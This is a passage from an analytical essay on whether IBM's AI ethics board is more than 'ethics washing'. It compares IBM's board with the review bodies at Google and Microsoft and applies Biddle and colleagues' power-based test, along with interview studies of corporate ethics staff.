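|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | About 20 department leaders in 2021 | The Policy Advisory Committee oversees the board, but its power over individual cases is unclear | Custom facial recognition for fever screening | No counts of cases or outcomes | New name; Montgomery left in 2025 |
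| Google | Lemonaid: about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers. Review council: over a dozen top executives and engineers | The executive council decided cases affecting several products; who could overrule it is unclear | Credit scoring; new emotion-reading services; a general-purpose facial recognition service, held back in 2018 | Annual reports with changing measures: 500+ reviews in 2023, 350+ exercises by a team that attacks Google's own systems in 2025 | Central review team broken up; new launch forums; list of banned uses removed |
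| Microsoft | Sensitive Uses panel: specialists in human rights, data science and engineering | Unclear; Smith and Scott lead the council that supervises the program | Some unnamed applications | Annual count of Sensitive Uses cases: 450+ in the latest year | Rewritten internal standard; a program for emerging technologies since 2025 |

Microsoft discloses the most about its current caseload, and Google has disclosed the most informative refusal, but these disclosures don't establish which company's reviewers are strictest. IBM mainly serves businesses and governments, while Google and Microsoft also release products to the public, so their reviewers see different risks and the companies give up different amounts of revenue when a project is refused. The companies also count cases differently. A project that Microsoft logs as a Sensitive Uses case might be settled by a focal point at IBM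 and never reach the board.

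## Is the board ethics washing, and how could an outsider tell?

The board is probably more than a symbolic office, since it has turned away at least one client and IBM requires its approval for certain uses of AI. But IBM has published too little to show whether the board can keep up with the company's work, or whether it holds to its principles when a large contract is at stake. If it fails at either, IBM could still be ethics washing, which means signaling a commitment to ethics without sufficiently acting on it.

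### The charge

In April 2019, days after Google dissolved its external council, the AI researcher Ben Wagner accused technology companies of ethics washing, which he described as "using ethics as a tool to reach an end, like avoiding regulation" (quoted in O'Brien and Lerman). On this account, a company sets up an ethics body without real power, points to it when critics or lawmakers complain, and carries on as before. Wagner said a board was not enough without an institutional framework to hold the company accountable.

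Wagner had made a fuller case in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018), a short book chapter. Wagner wrote that governments unable or unwilling to regulate technology were treating ethics as the soft option. The chapter proposes six minimum criteria for a serious approach to ethics. A company should involve outsiders early and regularly, accept independent external oversight, explain its decisions and justify its choice of values. Its ethics commitments should not replace human rights, and it should state what happens when they conflict with the law.

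IBM does reasonably well on values. It publishes its principles, though it has revised them. The 2024 white paper lists five "pillars of trust", while IBM's current web page lists four and treats explainability as part of transparency. IBM does badly on oversight and explanation. It has not named any outside body that supervises the board, and it has explained almost none of the board's decisions.

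Jascha Galaski objects, in the Reuters report on Euronews, that company committees cannot realistically be independent. Unlike Wagner's charge of pretense, this objection would apply even if every member of IBM's board were sincere, because they would still depend on IBM for their pay and promotion.

Other observers were more generous. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told O'Brien and Lerman that corporate ethics efforts were a positive step, though a chief executive would still decide which advice to follow. Joanna Bryson, a computing professor who had agreed to join Google's council, thought companies worried about liability and wanted to show they had tried to build products properly. If Bryson is right, a company has a selfish reason to keep a record of its reviews, and perhaps to make them work. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics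 Bashing*, warns that critics can make the opposite error of dismissing ethics itself because companies misuse the word.

### IBM's position on regulation

IBM has supported some AI laws, which one would not expect if it were using the board to avoid regulation. IBM says that since the board began it has argued for "precision regulation", which puts the strictest rules on the riskiest uses, and that it backed the risk-based approach of the EU AI Act. In an early policy paper, IBM called on companies to appoint a lead AI ethics official and assess every system's potential for harm, steps that governments could reinforce, according to MC Press Online's *Davos Panel Hosted By IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Explores Precision Regulation*. IBM also says that companies that build or deploy AI should not be immune from liability.

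This counts against the simplest version of Wagner's charge, because a company that wanted no regulation would be unlikely to argue for its own liability. But a risk-based law regulates many uses of AI only lightly, so a company might support one to prevent a stricter one. IBM also sells consulting to help clients prepare for the EU law.

IBM opposes licensing, under which developers would need a government's permission to build or release certain AI systems. It argues that open development is safer and encourages innovation. It also has a commercial interest, because it releases its Granite models openly and licensing could restrict that. But opposing one form of regulation is not ethics washing. Someone with no stake in IBM could oppose licensing because small developers might not be able to afford it.

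The board's own part in this work is more relevant. In its 2024 white paper, IBM describes its opposition to licensing in a chapter on the board's influence, and Roslyn Docktor, a board member who works on technology policy, writes that the board "educates lawmakers on AI regulation". So IBM uses the board to influence legislation, as Wagner's charge would predict. But IBM does not argue in the white paper that the board makes laws unnecessary, and a board with real authority over projects could also advise lawmakers.

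### A test based on behavior

IBM's motives are hard to establish from outside. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) avoid this problem by defining ethics washing in terms of whether an organization's conduct sufficiently matches the commitment it advertises, regardless of intent. They don't specify how close the match has to be, but suggest that a gap matters more when it could lead to severe harm, such as a false arrest.

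Their main concern is the symbolic ethics office, which a company advertises as promoting ethical conduct but which does not change what the company does. They argue that an office escapes this description if, and only if, it has power inside the organization. Borrowing from a 1971 theory of how departments gain power, they set three conditions:

- **It copes with uncertainty.** Nobody can fully predict how an AI system will affect people or how regulators will react, and the office influences decisions that carry these risks.
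- **It is hard to replace.** Its members combine knowledge of ethics and AI that the company could not easily find elsewhere.
- **It is central.** Its work connects with that of other departments, and the company's main business would soon suffer if the office stopped working.

An office needs at least a little of each, and the more it has, the more powerful it is.

Centrality is probably the hardest for an ethics office to achieve. If IBM closed the board tomorrow and dropped the approval requirement, many projects might simply move faster. Biddle and colleagues argue that a company comes to need an ethics office when customers, regulators, major investors or hard-to-replace employees can penalize it for misconduct. For IBM, the pressure probably comes mostly from the EU AI Act and from business clients who must also comply with it.

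Outsiders can rarely observe any of this directly, so Biddle and colleagues add a rule that a company that advertises its ethics office owes good-faith answers to people who ask how the office works. Detailed and favorable answers are good reason to believe that the office is genuine, while silence or an unsatisfactory reply is a reason to believe that the company is ethics washing. Other evidence can overturn the inference, since a company might take ethics seriously and still answer badly.

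The rule applies to IBM, which advertises the board heavily. But failing to publish something is different from refusing to answer a question about it, and there is no public sign that anyone has asked IBM the questions Biddle and colleagues propose. Wilding's report on the Home Office contract comes closest, but it is unclear whether Wilding asked about the board. IBM's silence so far is only weak evidence of ethics washing. The evidence would be much stronger if a journalist or researcher sent IBM the questions and got no useful answer.

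### Applying the test to IBM

Biddle and colleagues use Google's external council as their example and do not assess IBM. The table applies six of their questions to IBM using the public record, so the answers are not theirs.

| Question | Public evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Can the board refuse projects, and does it? | Montgomery described one refusal to Reuters | How many it has refused, and whether senior leaders can reverse a refusal |
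| Do some projects need its approval? | Reed mentions a list of uses that do | The list itself, and whether the board looks again once a system is in use |
| Do business units comply? | IBM says its governance program monitors AI in use and makes business units accountable | Figures on checks, breaches or penalties |
| What is its budget? | None | The amount, and who sets it |
| How many people work on it full time? | About 20 department leaders sat on it in 2021, presumably alongside their main jobs | The number of support staff, and how much time focal points spend on reviews |
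| Who assesses its performance? | The Policy Advisory Committee oversees it | The criteria, the results and any outside assessor |

The refusal and the list of uses suggest that the board has some power. By Biddle and colleagues' standard, an ethics office with any power is more than symbolic, so the board probably is too. The main weakness in this conclusion is that one fact comes from an IBM executive and the other from an article that IBM published.

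IBM hired an external firm to review its greenhouse gas figures for 2025. It could similarly hire a firm to examine a sample of the board's decisions and check whether business units followed them.

### How a powerful board can still fail

Biddle and colleagues also describe how a company can be ethics washing even when its ethics office has power. An under-resourced office, for example, acts on its principles but cannot oversee the whole company. This is the most plausible concern about IBM, because the board relies on focal points to cover most of the company and IBM has not said how many there are.

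A selectively committed office applies its principles but sets them aside when they are inconvenient, for instance by letting a product skip review to meet a deadline. The Home Office contract could be an example if the board never saw it, or if the board approved work it would have refused for a smaller client.

A co-opted office goes further and uses its power to help conceal misconduct. No public evidence points to this at IBM.

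### What people inside other companies report

Most of what is known about the board comes from IBM's executives. Two interview studies give the views of people who do similar work elsewhere.

Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight worked in organizations with a review board: four in health care, two in finance, one in technology and one in government. Five of these boards could stop a project. The technology company's board could not, so if IBM's board makes binding decisions, it has more authority than the closest example in the study.

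Almost nobody could say how to tell whether a board was succeeding. Some organizations counted reviews or approvals, but no one said what number would count as success, and one finance company judged success by the absence of public failures. IBM is therefore not unusual in lacking a good measure of success, but that does not explain why it withholds simple counts. The most commonly named challenge was the tension between responsible AI and profit, which 13 of the 17 people mentioned. Four worried that governance could become marketing.

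*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars. It found that companies' stated policies often had little connection to what product teams did. Launch dates took priority over ethics reviews, and companies rewarded measurable results, which ethics staff struggled to provide. Frequent reorganizations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff depended on.

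Speaking up could also be risky. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to become a whistleblower with no protection. Ethics staff wanted leaders to require early reviews, and they wanted the authority to demand changes before a launch. IBM seems to have given its board that authority for some uses. Only focal points could tell an outsider whether they can object to a lucrative project without damaging their own careers.

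Ali and colleagues think that ethics washing is too simple an explanation for what they found. Ethics staff did get products changed, but their success often depended on whether they could persuade a particular manager. For *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, Taylor and Dencik (2020) interviewed people in industry, activists and scholars, and found that firms varied considerably in how they used ethics. Business units inside a company of IBM's size may vary just as much, with strict reviews in one and lax reviews in another.

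The 2023 and 2024 studies are small, and the people who agreed to talk may not be typical. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Neither study names the companies, so readers cannot tell whether IBM was among them.

### Ethics or compliance?

IBM runs the board's work through its Integrated Governance Program, an expansion of its privacy program. The program includes a baseline of principles shared by AI regulations and voluntary commitments. IBM says the arrangement provides "continuous compliance" and helps it bring products to market quickly.

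This probably makes the board more central. A business unit might ignore an ethics committee, but it has good reason to take privacy law seriously, and a shared process makes the ethics review harder to skip. Ten of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed said responsible AI governance works best when it is part of an organization's existing governance. More interviewees named this factor than any other.

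Reviewers could start to ask only whether a project is legal. Biddle and colleagues point out that companies that advertise their ethics usually imply that they do more than the law requires, so a board that checked only legality would fall short of IBM's advertising. The fever-screening refusal, which Montgomery did not attribute to any law, suggests that the board once went further. The baseline also includes voluntary commitments, although IBM can choose which to sign.

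Combining compliance and ethics review could also make the board less necessary, since IBM could close it and lose little if lawyers and privacy staff did most of the reviewing. A recent case in which the board refused or changed a lawful project would be the best evidence that compliance has not replaced ethics.

### Would outsiders do better?

Galaski's preferred remedy, external oversight, also has drawbacks. Schuett and colleagues note that employees understand how their company works and can get information from coworkers, whereas outsiders depend heavily on what the company chooses to share. The company can delay that information or bury it in long documents. But members of an internal board have less protection if they argue for something unpopular.

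An external board can sign a contract that makes its decisions legally binding. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Its budget is $20 million a year, which Meta pays into a trust several years in advance, making it harder for the company to use the money as leverage. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept a board that independent.

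Board members from outside a company can also resign in public. In 2022, nine of the 11 members of Axon's ethics board quit after the company, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. An IBM executive who protested in the same way would risk their job, so the public is less likely to get such a warning from IBM's board.

### Is the test too demanding?

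Biddle and colleagues consider the objection that an ethics office without power might still do some good. For example, a researcher might read one of the office's flyers about social responsibility and think about a harm they would otherwise have missed. Biddle and colleagues accept that this could happen, but reply that such an office is still performative, though the company is not necessarily ethics washing.

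This reply does not fully work, because they define a symbolic office as one that does not promote ethical values, and the flyers in their example did promote them. The problem is worse if Schuett and colleagues are right that most ethics boards are an extra layer of defense, supporting or duplicating work that others already do. Such a backup might occasionally catch a dangerous mistake, but the company could close it without disrupting its business, so it would fail the centrality condition.

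The objection does not help IBM much, because IBM presents the board as a body that makes decisions, not as encouragement or backup. Asking whether the board has power over decisions only holds IBM to its own description. If anything, the test is too lenient, because even a little power is enough to pass, and a board that had refused a single project in seven years could still count as more than symbolic.
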